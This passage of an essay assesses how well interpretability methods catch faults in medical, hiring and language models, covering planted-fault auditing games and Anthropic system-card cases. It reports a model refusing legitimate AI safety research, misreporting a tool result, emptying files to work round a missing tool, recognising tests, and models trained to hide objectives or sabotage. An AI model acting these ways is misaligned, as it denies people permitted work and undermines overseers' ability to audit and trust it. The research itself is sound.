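It also would not have shown where the model would do worst. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports lower accuracy in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the coefficients were fixed. The hospitals where the model did worse therefore used the same formula as those where it did better.

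Epic's second version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees and is harder to read, but it works better. In four health systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues measured an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The improvement isn't evidence against readable models, because Epic also addressed the earlier methodological problems and let each hospital tune the model to its own patients. More than 100 organizations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

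### "Certain kinds of fault escape inspection"

Escaped faults are the right place to look for evidence that inspection can miss a given kind of fault. If inspection misses one model trained to predict the wrong thing, that kind of fault can escape, even if inspection has caught a hundred others like it.

Published failures alone can't show which kind of fault inspection catches more often, because they leave out the faults it caught before launch. Suppose the public record contains 30 models with a badly chosen target and 10 that rely on a misleading cue. Inspection may have caught 270 of 300 bad targets before launch (90%), but only 10 of 20 misleading cues (50%). A more common kind of fault can account for most of the published failures even if inspection is better at finding it.

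As with a single miss, the evidence has to come from models that someone inspected, which rules out the risk algorithm and, as far as anyone knows, the sepsis model. But a second argument for the conclusion needs no sample of failures. If two situations involve the same model and the same inputs, and differ only in what is true of the people concerned, the explanation will be the same in both, so a reviewer can't tell from the explanation alone which situation she is in. For example, she can't tell from the explanation of a model that predicts cost whether cost is a good measure of need or a biased one.

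I think this is the strongest criticism of explanation methods that the two medical cases support, and it applies well beyond medicine. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects where police look, and hiring algorithms predict supervisors' ratings, which may be prejudiced.

The argument concerns only explanations on their own, but a reviewer also has her own knowledge. A clinician who sees antibiotics in the formula can work out the problem because she knows when doctors prescribe them. The argument also doesn't cover misleading cues, such as a smile detector's reliance on the window behind the driver. Explanation methods are mainly supposed to find such cues, so it is somewhat unfair to blame inspection for a badly chosen target.

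Developers therefore need outcome audits, no matter how high inspection's catch rate turns out to be. Obermeyer told *Scientific American* that he hoped manufacturers would run a basic set of audits "before their product touches a real patient." Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Nature* in 2019 that more developers were running such tests than before, but not enough.

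### Who has to produce the evidence?

Critics can reasonably answer the survivorship objection by pointing out that anyone can claim successes nobody has seen. A company that vetted its models by tossing a coin could say that the coin had stopped hundreds of bad launches, all confidential, and that the public hears only about the failures. Since the same defense would work for a coin, it gives no reason to trust explanation methods.

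Critics can add that developers and the companies that sell explanation tools are better placed to settle the matter, because they have the review files and outsiders don't. The people who promote the methods are also asking others to spend time and money on them.

Some researchers in the field accept much of this. Orgad and colleagues write that practitioners need decisive evidence that interpretability methods beat the alternatives with little extra effort, and that many lines of research lack such evidence. They hold the research community responsible for rewarding useful work and measuring whether findings lead to better decisions. They also think the field is too young to dismiss.

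The critics are right that the survivorship objection provides no evidence of a high catch rate. But in their coin example, we know the toss is useless because we know how coins work, not because of the public record. An excellent reviewer who never published anything would also have no public record of pre-launch catches. Critics therefore need a reason other than the public record to think explanation methods are as useless as a coin toss.

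The lack of published pre-launch catches supports neither verdict on the methods, as long as such catches almost never become public. If they became public fairly often, their absence would count against the methods, as the earlier calculations showed. The public record gives us no good evidence that inspection catches many faults, but the claim that it catches few needs evidence too.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing what to believe with what to do. A hospital can reasonably refuse to pay for an explanation tool until the seller shows that it works, without concluding that it doesn't. A bank that already inspects its models shouldn't stop merely because the news reports many failures. The burden of proof should be heaviest for a developer who wants to use inspection instead of an outcome audit, because others will be harmed if the developer is wrong.

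Defenders should start with specific faults caught before launch, where an explanation method gave the first sign of trouble, the developer acted on it, and ordinary tests would probably have missed the fault. One such case would prove that inspection can work, but the catch rate could still be low. To show that it is high, defenders would also have to count the faults that turned up later in models that had passed inspection. They should also say beforehand what would change their minds. If several developers opened their review files and the files contained hardly any catches, defenders who then appealed to other hidden files would be doing what critics complain about.

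To show that inspection rarely catches faults, critics need faulty models that people are known to have inspected, and a count of how often the inspectors missed the fault. One document could be enough to show that inspection missed a particular fault. For example, Epic or one of its customers could release a review from before the sepsis model went live, showing that reviewers looked at the weight on antibiotics and approved it.

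## What do the pre-launch catches that became public show?

Defenders of explanation methods can point to a few faults that were found before launch and later became public. Of the five cases below, only the oldest comes close to meeting three conditions: an explanation method revealed the fault first, ordinary tests would have missed it, and the developer acted on it.

| Case | Did an explanation method give the first sign? | Would ordinary tests have missed the fault? | What changed? | Why is it public? |
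|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk model, 1990s | Yes, in a simpler model trained on the same data | Yes | The team rejected its most accurate model | The researchers published it |
| Pneumonia X-ray models, 2018 | Partly | Only tests at the hospitals that supplied the training data | Nothing, as no launch was planned | Research paper |
| Covid-19 X-ray models, 2021 | Partly | Some of it | Nothing, as no launch was planned | Research paper |
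| Amazon's hiring tool, 2015 | Unknown | Not a comparison of men's and women's scores | Amazon edited the models and later ended the project | Insiders spoke to Reuters |
| Claude Opus 4.6 answering in the wrong language, 2026 | No, the answers showed it | No | Not reported | Anthropic published it |

### A model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. This accuracy made the network a strong candidate for a clinical trial.

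Another of the project's models, made up of readable if-then rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia (Caruana, 2017, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*). The team asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals had usually admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have withheld the care that was keeping patients with asthma alive.

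An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed this. The asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so predicting low risk was correct for them. An outcome audit could have found the problem, but only after hospitals had started sending asthmatic patients home.

The discovery led the team to give up the neural network and go ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but the team could correct it by changing a single weight. Caruana and colleagues knew of ways to repair the network too, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. They still rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

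The team found the fault in the rules, not by inspecting the neural network. They inferred that the network, a more accurate model trained on the same data, must have learned it too. The inference was sensible, but it makes the case better evidence for building readable models than for tools that try to explain unreadable ones.

The inspection also seems to have missed some faults. About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They trained a generalized additive model of the kind that Kaur and colleagues tested, extended to include some pairs of inputs. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843). Its curves again showed the asthma pattern, along with a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive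 care, but had not confirmed it.

Nobody in the original project had recognized these two patterns. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, asks what other "bad patterns" the rules had missed. If these two patterns are faults, as suspected, the 1990s team caught one of at least three similar faults. The logistic regression may have contained the other two, even though the team chose it because people could read it.

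The new model's plots also exposed an oddity in the data that measuring accuracy would not have revealed. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Whoever prepared the data had entered zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rates were normal.

The asthma rule alone did not show that anything was wrong. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating how many patients will survive should want a model with this pattern, because it makes the forecasts more accurate. The pattern is a fault only if a hospital uses the model to decide who gets care. As with the algorithm that predicted medical costs, reviewers needed to know something about the patients that no explanation of the model contained, but here they could ask doctors who knew it.

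The case is famous largely because Caruana and colleagues used it to introduce a paper about their own method for building accurate, readable models. A project in which the rules contained nothing strange would have made a poor introduction, though that is no reason to doubt the story.

### X-ray models that recognized the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained neural networks on X-rays from different hospitals. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so a model could do well by identifying where an image came from. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an area under the curve of 0.861.

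The researchers trained one network to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Heatmaps showed that it had learned to detect, among other things, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

A test on new images from the same two hospitals would have missed the problem, because those images would also reflect the difference in pneumonia rates. A model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on that kind of test, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. The main evidence of trouble therefore came from an output test at a third hospital. The heatmaps helped explain the drop by showing one way a network can recognize a hospital.

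*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) makes a stronger case for inspection. Early in the pandemic, researchers often took their Covid-19 images from one collection and their images of healthy people from another, so a network could separate the two groups by any difference between the collections, without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on such data and examined them with heatmaps and with a technique that alters an image until it looks like one from the other group. Besides the lungs, the networks relied on text markers at the edges of the images and on the patient's position.

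These networks also did much worse on images from new hospitals, so an output test would have revealed a problem here too. But DeGrave and colleagues argue that such a test isn't enough, because a new hospital may share some of the same shortcuts, for example if it also uses a different type of scanner for its sickest patients. The model would then pass the test for the wrong reasons, and only inspecting the model would reveal this.

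Neither study is fully a pre-launch catch, because both teams trained their networks to study how such models fail, and no hospital was waiting to install them. The studies show that heatmaps can reveal a misleading cue to researchers who already suspect one, but a developer hoping to launch may look less carefully.

### Amazon's hiring tool

People often cite Amazon's hiring tool as an example of a company catching its own biased algorithm. Nearly everything the public knows about it comes from a Reuters report by Jeffrey Dastin, *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool That Showed Bias Against Women* (2018), which relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project.

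Amazon began building a tool in 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. It trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realized that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models penalized résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to ignore these terms but couldn't be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

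Reuters did not report how Amazon's specialists found the bias, so we can't tell whether inspection or output testing revealed it. The details about particular words suggest inspection. Someone may have read the weights the models gave to each term, or removed "women's" from a résumé and seen the score change. But the first sign could equally have come from comparing men's and women's average scores, which can be done without knowing what the models relied on. The team may also have done both, starting with the scores and then looking for the words responsible.

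It is also unclear whether Amazon caught the bias before launch. Reuters's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The project ended partly because of the bias, but also because the tool often recommended unqualified people and executives had lost hope in it.

Unlike the other cases, this one became public without the developer's consent. It shows that a company can find a serious fault, act on it and say nothing for years, which is a premise of the survivorship objection. But it doesn't support the further claim that explanation methods are responsible for such unpublicized catches.

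### How a natural language autoencoder works

The most detailed recent case is Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic released in February 2026. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Anthropic's researchers investigated with a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains the tool in detail.

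A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, the activation. A natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the model to translate this list into text and back:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
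3. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance between h and ĥ as small as possible.

The idea is that the reconstructor can recover the activation only if the description contains the information that was in it. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so they left 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained.

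This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first train both copies on another model's summaries of ordinary text, then penalize the verbalizer for straying too far during the main training. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. This lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

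The descriptions still contain many false details. For a prompt about a man grabbing a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes are more reliable than specific ones, and that claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text the model was reading, and nobody can check claims about the model's internal reasoning in the same way.

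### Why did Claude answer in Russian?

In the main example, a user writes in English, late at night, about drinking vodka while their mother sleeps in the next room, and the model replies in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian at the word "next", several words before the vodka, which suggests that the vodka alone does not explain the reply. At the word "sitting", one description referred to "broken English, likely translated from Russian", according to the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its testing of the model.

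These early references suggested that the model had learned to look for faint signs of a user's native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples were malformed, with the prompt translated into English but the answer mistakenly left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the prompt's original language and reply in it. The researchers later found training data that fitted this description.

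They also made three other checks:

- A second tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into components called features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. A feature for Russia became active at the same word, "next".
- The researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.
- They examined five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages. In each, the descriptions mentioned the right language long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

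The training data is the strongest evidence here, because the hypothesis predicted an unusual kind of error and the researchers then found it there. The Russia feature is weaker evidence because both tools read the same model's activations.

None of these checks proves that the malformed data caused the switching. To show that, the researchers would need to train the model without those examples and see whether the switching stopped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the data "corroborated" their hypothesis. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), goes further and refers to "training data that caused this". Neither publication reports a retraining experiment or what happened to the data, although the problem is described only in early versions of the model.

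Inspection didn't find the fault, which would have been obvious to anyone who saw an English question answered in Russian. The autoencoder helped the researchers find the probable cause, which can be just as valuable to a developer but doesn't count toward the share of faults that a method catches. Even without the autoencoder, the cause might have been fairly easy to find by searching the training data for pairs in which the two languages differ.

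Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the tool's main advantage is that it can suggest explanations nobody has thought to ask about. If they had asked another tool whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, it might have just guessed yes. But the autoencoder takes too much compute to use everywhere. It writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, and becomes impractical on texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Researchers therefore have to choose where to use it, and an obvious place is a conversation where something has already gone wrong.

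### Other faults in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model announced in April 2026, describe other problems that its researchers examined with explanation methods. The first sign of each of the three Opus problems below came from a source other than these methods.

| Problem in Claude Opus 4.6 | How it came to light | What inspection added |
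|---|---|---|
| The model misreported the results of software tools | Automated tests of its behavior | It had already worked out the right answer and relied on that instead of the tool's wrong one |
| It repeatedly wrote an answer that it had just calculated to be wrong | A review of training data | It had probably memorized a wrong answer that training had rewarded |
| It refused to help with legitimate AI safety research | Reports about earlier models from the UK AI Security Institute | It represented the requests as harmful or deceptive |

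In the first of these, inspection initially suggested the wrong explanation. The researchers had given the model a tool that returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected a deliberate lie. They then traced which features had contributed to the answer and found that the model's own earlier calculation had outweighed the tool's result. The deception features became active after the model had given its answer, which Anthropic interprets as the model registering the discrepancy.

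A better example of a discovery that depends on inspection is that models often seem to recognize that they are being tested without mentioning it, so reading their answers would not reveal it. A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may behave worse in real use. According to Anthropic, the autoencoder's descriptions showed signs of this recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

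When researchers suppressed one of Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, the model misbehaved moderately more often in automated audits, mostly by going along with harmful requests. Three other versions of the intervention had much smaller effects, and misbehavior stayed near zero in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail.

The 26% is hard to verify because no one can directly observe whether a model has recognized a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that signs of recognition generally became rarer when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, as they should if the measure works. But in the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested in more conversations than the autoencoder flagged. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer, so they could easily have missed the relevant passage.

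Anthropic also used features to search for problems while training Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) says researchers sampled training episodes and flagged those where a feature for something like deception or unsafe behavior was unusually active. Another model then grouped the flagged episodes, and people reviewed the worst. In one episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it did so. Rewarding this workaround could have taught the model to ignore restrictions.

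Anthropic writes that it sometimes mitigated training problems that this monitoring found. These may be real pre-launch catches, in which inspection gave the first sign of a problem and the developer acted on it. However, the system card doesn't report a fix for any of the episodes it describes in detail, and a person or another model reading the same transcripts might have noticed many of the same actions.

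Inspection did worse than a much simpler method when the researchers tried to explain why some reckless behavior had become more common in the later stages of training. They found it difficult to attribute the change to particular internal features, but in some cases they could explain it by searching the training data for key phrases or commands.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that some kinds of misbehavior had increased, but none enough to affect the company's assessment of whether to deploy the model. The company did restrict Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, largely because tests had shown that it could find and exploit serious security flaws. The effects of inspection that Anthropic describes were on training and on how much to trust its tests. The evidence comes from a single company with an unusually large research program on reading activations,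 so other developers may have less to report.

### The bias in favor of explanation methods

Most pre-launch catches never become public, and some kinds are more likely to than others. In every case here except Amazon's tool, the people who found the fault, or their employer, chose to publish it. Researchers need interesting results, companies that sell explanation tools need customers, and AI laboratories want people to believe that they can understand their models. A heatmap that highlights a metal token makes a memorable figure, but it would be hard to publish a hundred heatmaps that showed nothing unusual, or a routine test that found a more serious fault.

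The examples shown within the published cases are also selected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the descriptions they display "curated excerpts", and Anthropic presents its flagged training episodes as "a few examples (out of many more)". Selecting examples is normal when explaining a method, but readers can't use them to estimate how often the method produces something useful.

This bias could greatly change the earlier estimates of the catch rate. In the invented example with 67 public cases, the upper limit of 71% was based on the assumption that inspection catches were as likely to become public as other pre-launch catches. If inspection catches were 50 times as likely to become public, the limit would fall to about 5%.

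Developers don't publish only their successes. Anthropic has reported false details in the autoencoder's descriptions, the phrase search that worked where inspection had struggled, and a comparison of Opus 4.6's features at different stages of training that turned up nothing particularly concerning. The same comparison on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had revealed a dramatic increase in signs that it recognized safety tests. Reporting both results is good practice, and if developers did so for every inspection, it would be possible to calculate how often they find something. (Laboratories also publish success rates on models they have deliberately altered, but those are experiments rather than catches.)

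The asthma rule probably refutes the claim that explanation methods never find anything useful before launch. But the public cases provide very little evidence of how often the methods do so, because nobody knows what share of such catches becomes public.

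## How well do explanation methods find faults that researchers planted?

When researchers plant faults in models, they can count the faults an explanation method misses as well as those it finds. If they plant 50 faults and an investigator using the method finds 20, the catch rate is 40%, and the 30 misses count even if nobody would have reported them. Wald's proposed experiment with dummy bullets had a similar purpose, since it would have recorded every hit.

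### How researchers run the experiment

A complete experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers alter a model, usually by training it on data that contain the fault, and check that the fault took hold.
2. They hide the alteration from the investigators. They may also train a language model not to admit to it.
3. They give some investigators an explanation method. Others get the same model and the same budget without the method.
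4. They count how many planted faults each group finds, and how often each group reports a fault in a sound model.

The comparison group matters because an investigator who finds a fault while viewing a heatmap might have found it without one. False alarms matter because someone who calls every model faulty catches every faulty one. Suppose 5 of every 100 models contain a serious fault, and a method flags 60% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 3 faulty models and 9 or 10 sound ones, so about three-quarters of its warnings will be wrong, and a busy team may stop reading them. Many of the experiments below don't measure false alarms.

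### Heatmaps for faulty image classifiers

In an early experiment of this kind, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 methods that score the importance of each part of an image, including LIME and a version of SHAP. They created four kinds of fault:

| Fault | How the researchers created it | Did the heatmaps reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | Put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest | Yes, they highlighted the background |
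| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels on 10% of the training images | No, they looked much like heatmaps from a correctly trained model |
| Damaged weights | Reset the network's layers one by one, starting at the top | Not with several methods, whose heatmaps hardly changed when the upper layers did |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Showed pictures of clothing to networks that had learned from other images | Often not by eye, although the ranking of the pixels differed |

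The network learned the misleading cue. When the researchers showed it pictures of skies and bamboo with no animals, it still sorted 97% of them into "bird" and "dog" according to the background.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the breed the model predicted and a heatmap, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With two of the three heatmap methods they saw, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With the third, integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models.

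Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the background model didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected the models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because those models predicted the wrong breeds. In Kaur and colleagues' study, data scientists similarly noticed an odd plot but still approved the model.

People who know dog breeds can easily spot wrong predictions, and Adebayo and colleagues concede that people might rely more on heatmaps in an unfamiliar field. All the participants saw heatmaps, so the study also can't show how they would have judged the models without them.

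A sky behind every bird is an obvious cue to look for. Two years later, Adebayo and three co-authors studied misleading cues that the user doesn't already suspect, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They found heatmaps and two other types of explanation ineffective for detecting such cues, especially ones that were hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. The heatmaps also sometimes made it look as if a model relied on a cue when it didn't. Someone reviewing a model before launch is more likely to be in this situation than in that of the X-ray researchers, who already suspected a shortcut.

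### A language model with a hidden objective

For language models, researchers often call the experiment an auditing game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2025 in which Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded.

The model had learned to write answers that get high scores from its reward model, the program that grades a language model's answers during training. Its training data included an invented research paper about 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

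Four teams are too few to estimate a catch rate, and the result also depended on what the teams had access to. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success at this task in earlier work "crucially relied on training data access". *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports the same dependence for the AI agents that Anthropic used in place of human teams. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the altered model's own data, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about the invented research. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mostly as a complicated way to search for those documents.

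Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a new set of agents natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. The researchers trained the autoencoders only on generic text. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited the biases of reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Without the autoencoder | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
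| None | Anthropic reports success in under 3% of runs, even with other explanation tools | Success in 12% to 15% of runs |
| The first-stage data, which contained the invented research | Searching worked well on its own | No benefit |
| The data from every stage | Searching worked less well | More successes |

The agents did better with only the first-stage data than with all the data. They assumed the problem came from later training, so when they had the later data, they mostly looked there and missed the invented research.

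The first row is evidence that an explanation method can find what other tools miss. The success rate rose at least fourfold, although at least 85% of the runs still failed. But a developer usually has its own training data, and in this case searching it for "reward model" found the answer almost immediately. The autoencoder would be more useful for faults that no particular document describes, which may be common in practice.

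Some choices in this experiment probably helped the tool. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work on the same kind of altered model had found signs of the objective. Autoencoders trained on a later layer described individual biases but never the motive behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favors tools that supply it.

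The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found. It mostly helped them find the cause of a behavior they had already seen, much as it did when Claude answered English questions in Russian.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

One altered model can't show whether a tool works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56. They chose 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favoring Russia's interests. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

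An AI agent investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and had 16 attempts per model and tool. Chat alone found the hidden behavior in 35.5% of attempts. The three most successful tools all relied on outputs:

- Text completion gives the model a passage with no chat formatting and lets it continue. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of attempts with this tool.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own (53.2%).
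- Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer (51.6%).

These figures are for versions in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, none of the three tools did better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or alter activations might similarly improve if someone worked out how agents should use them.

At present those tools help only on the easier models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations with the same secrecy training. With the stronger secrecy training, agents with these tools did three to four points worse than agents that only chatted.

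A tool can do harm by wasting the agents' time. One tool alters activations to make a model more honest, but the altered models often generated confessions to misbehavior they had never learned. The agents followed these false leads, and their overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

In other attempts, the agents had good evidence but ignored it. One planted behavior was to write programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by showing features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap".

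Inspection clearly helped in some cases. Chat alone exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. But two of the output-based tools reached 15, so finding this bias didn't require inspection either.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a similar order in a later test on the same 56 models. The best tool that reads or alters internals succeeded 44% of the time, and another method reached 53%. The paper's own method, which trains a model to report behaviors it has learned, reached 59%. It is debatable whether this counts as model inspection, because the auditor relies on what the model reports about itself.

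All these success rates come from lenient scoring. The agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right, so nine wrong guesses didn't count against it. Every model also had a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would report one in a model that had none.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two harmless versions for comparison. A researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits had two hours to tell them apart and classified all five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would give that result one time in 32.

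But this was a success for output testing. An automated agent held conversations with the models, and the researcher read the most suspicious conversations. That reading was essential, because the agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The saboteurs in this two-hour test had not been trained to hide what they did, which made them easy to catch this way. Another conversational agent, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

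### Comparing explanation methods with simple alternatives

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that researchers should judge their methods by measured tasks like these. The team recommends choosing a task that a method can fail, then trying simple methods before complicated ones. A convincing account of what happens inside a model may be false, and a measured task gives researchers a chance to discover that. Earlier that year, the team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations.

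In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark around the simplest alternative, which is asking the model. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of those pieces. An AI agent saw ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one explanation method, and had to predict 90 others.

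Some of the models explained their decisions truthfully, while others gave no explanation or confidently described a false rule. When the explanations were true, asking the model for its explanation worked at least as well as any method that examined the model's internals. When explanations were missing or false, methods based on gradients improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. A gradient measures how much a small change in the input would change the output. Sparse autoencoders and two other kinds of tools gave no reliable benefit.

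Zhong and colleagues think this is because gradients track what affects the decision, while the other tools mostly show what information the model represents. If a form lists a car's color, the model will represent the color whether or not its decision rule uses color.

They also prove a limit on how much any tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the decisions the agent has already seen, V the model's own explanation and W the output of the tool. The best achievable accuracy with W exceeds the best achievable accuracy without it by at most

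√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W gives about Y once D, V and X are known. If the model's own explanation already settles the decision, I is zero, and even a perfect tool adds nothing. An experiment that lets investigators question a talkative model may therefore credit the tool with what the model would have told them anyway.

Gains of 3 to 5 points are small, given that each model had one short rule and the agent knew which ten pieces of information the model might use. But the agent saw only ten decisions, and the models were tiny by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to a large model that a developer studies at length.

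### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Testing explanation methods on planted faults is useful only if the task resembles finding faults that nobody planted. The main worry is that planted faults are too easy to find, because the training that puts them in leaves unusual traces.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each habit in different ways and adjusted the training so that the different versions of a model showed the habit about equally often. They then used activation oracles to look for the habit.

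The oracles' average accuracy was 41.1% on models trained directly, but only 16.3% on "distilled" models, which had learned the habit by imitating an altered model's answers. Accuracy was 10.8% when the researchers mixed the habit into a normal stage of the model's training, which is probably closer to how a natural fault arises. The ranking of the other training methods changed from one habit to another, so no simple correction would convert a success rate on planted faults into one for natural faults.

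These tests still gave the tool an advantage, because in the main experiments the investigators could compare the altered model with the original, which often isn't possible with a real system. The models had only about a billion parameters, and a large model with a dangerous behavior might be easier or harder to interpret.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Would this change your answer?*, where they looked for odd behavior that nobody had planted. In one example, the Gemma language model explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of the correct 2 to 11. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. When they renamed these "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

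Researchers collected over a thousand predictions that a particular change would affect Gemma's behavior, some true and some false, and asked an AI agent to judge each one. The agent always saw the conversation, and sometimes it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its judgments. Across the settings tested, the tools changed the area under the curve by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

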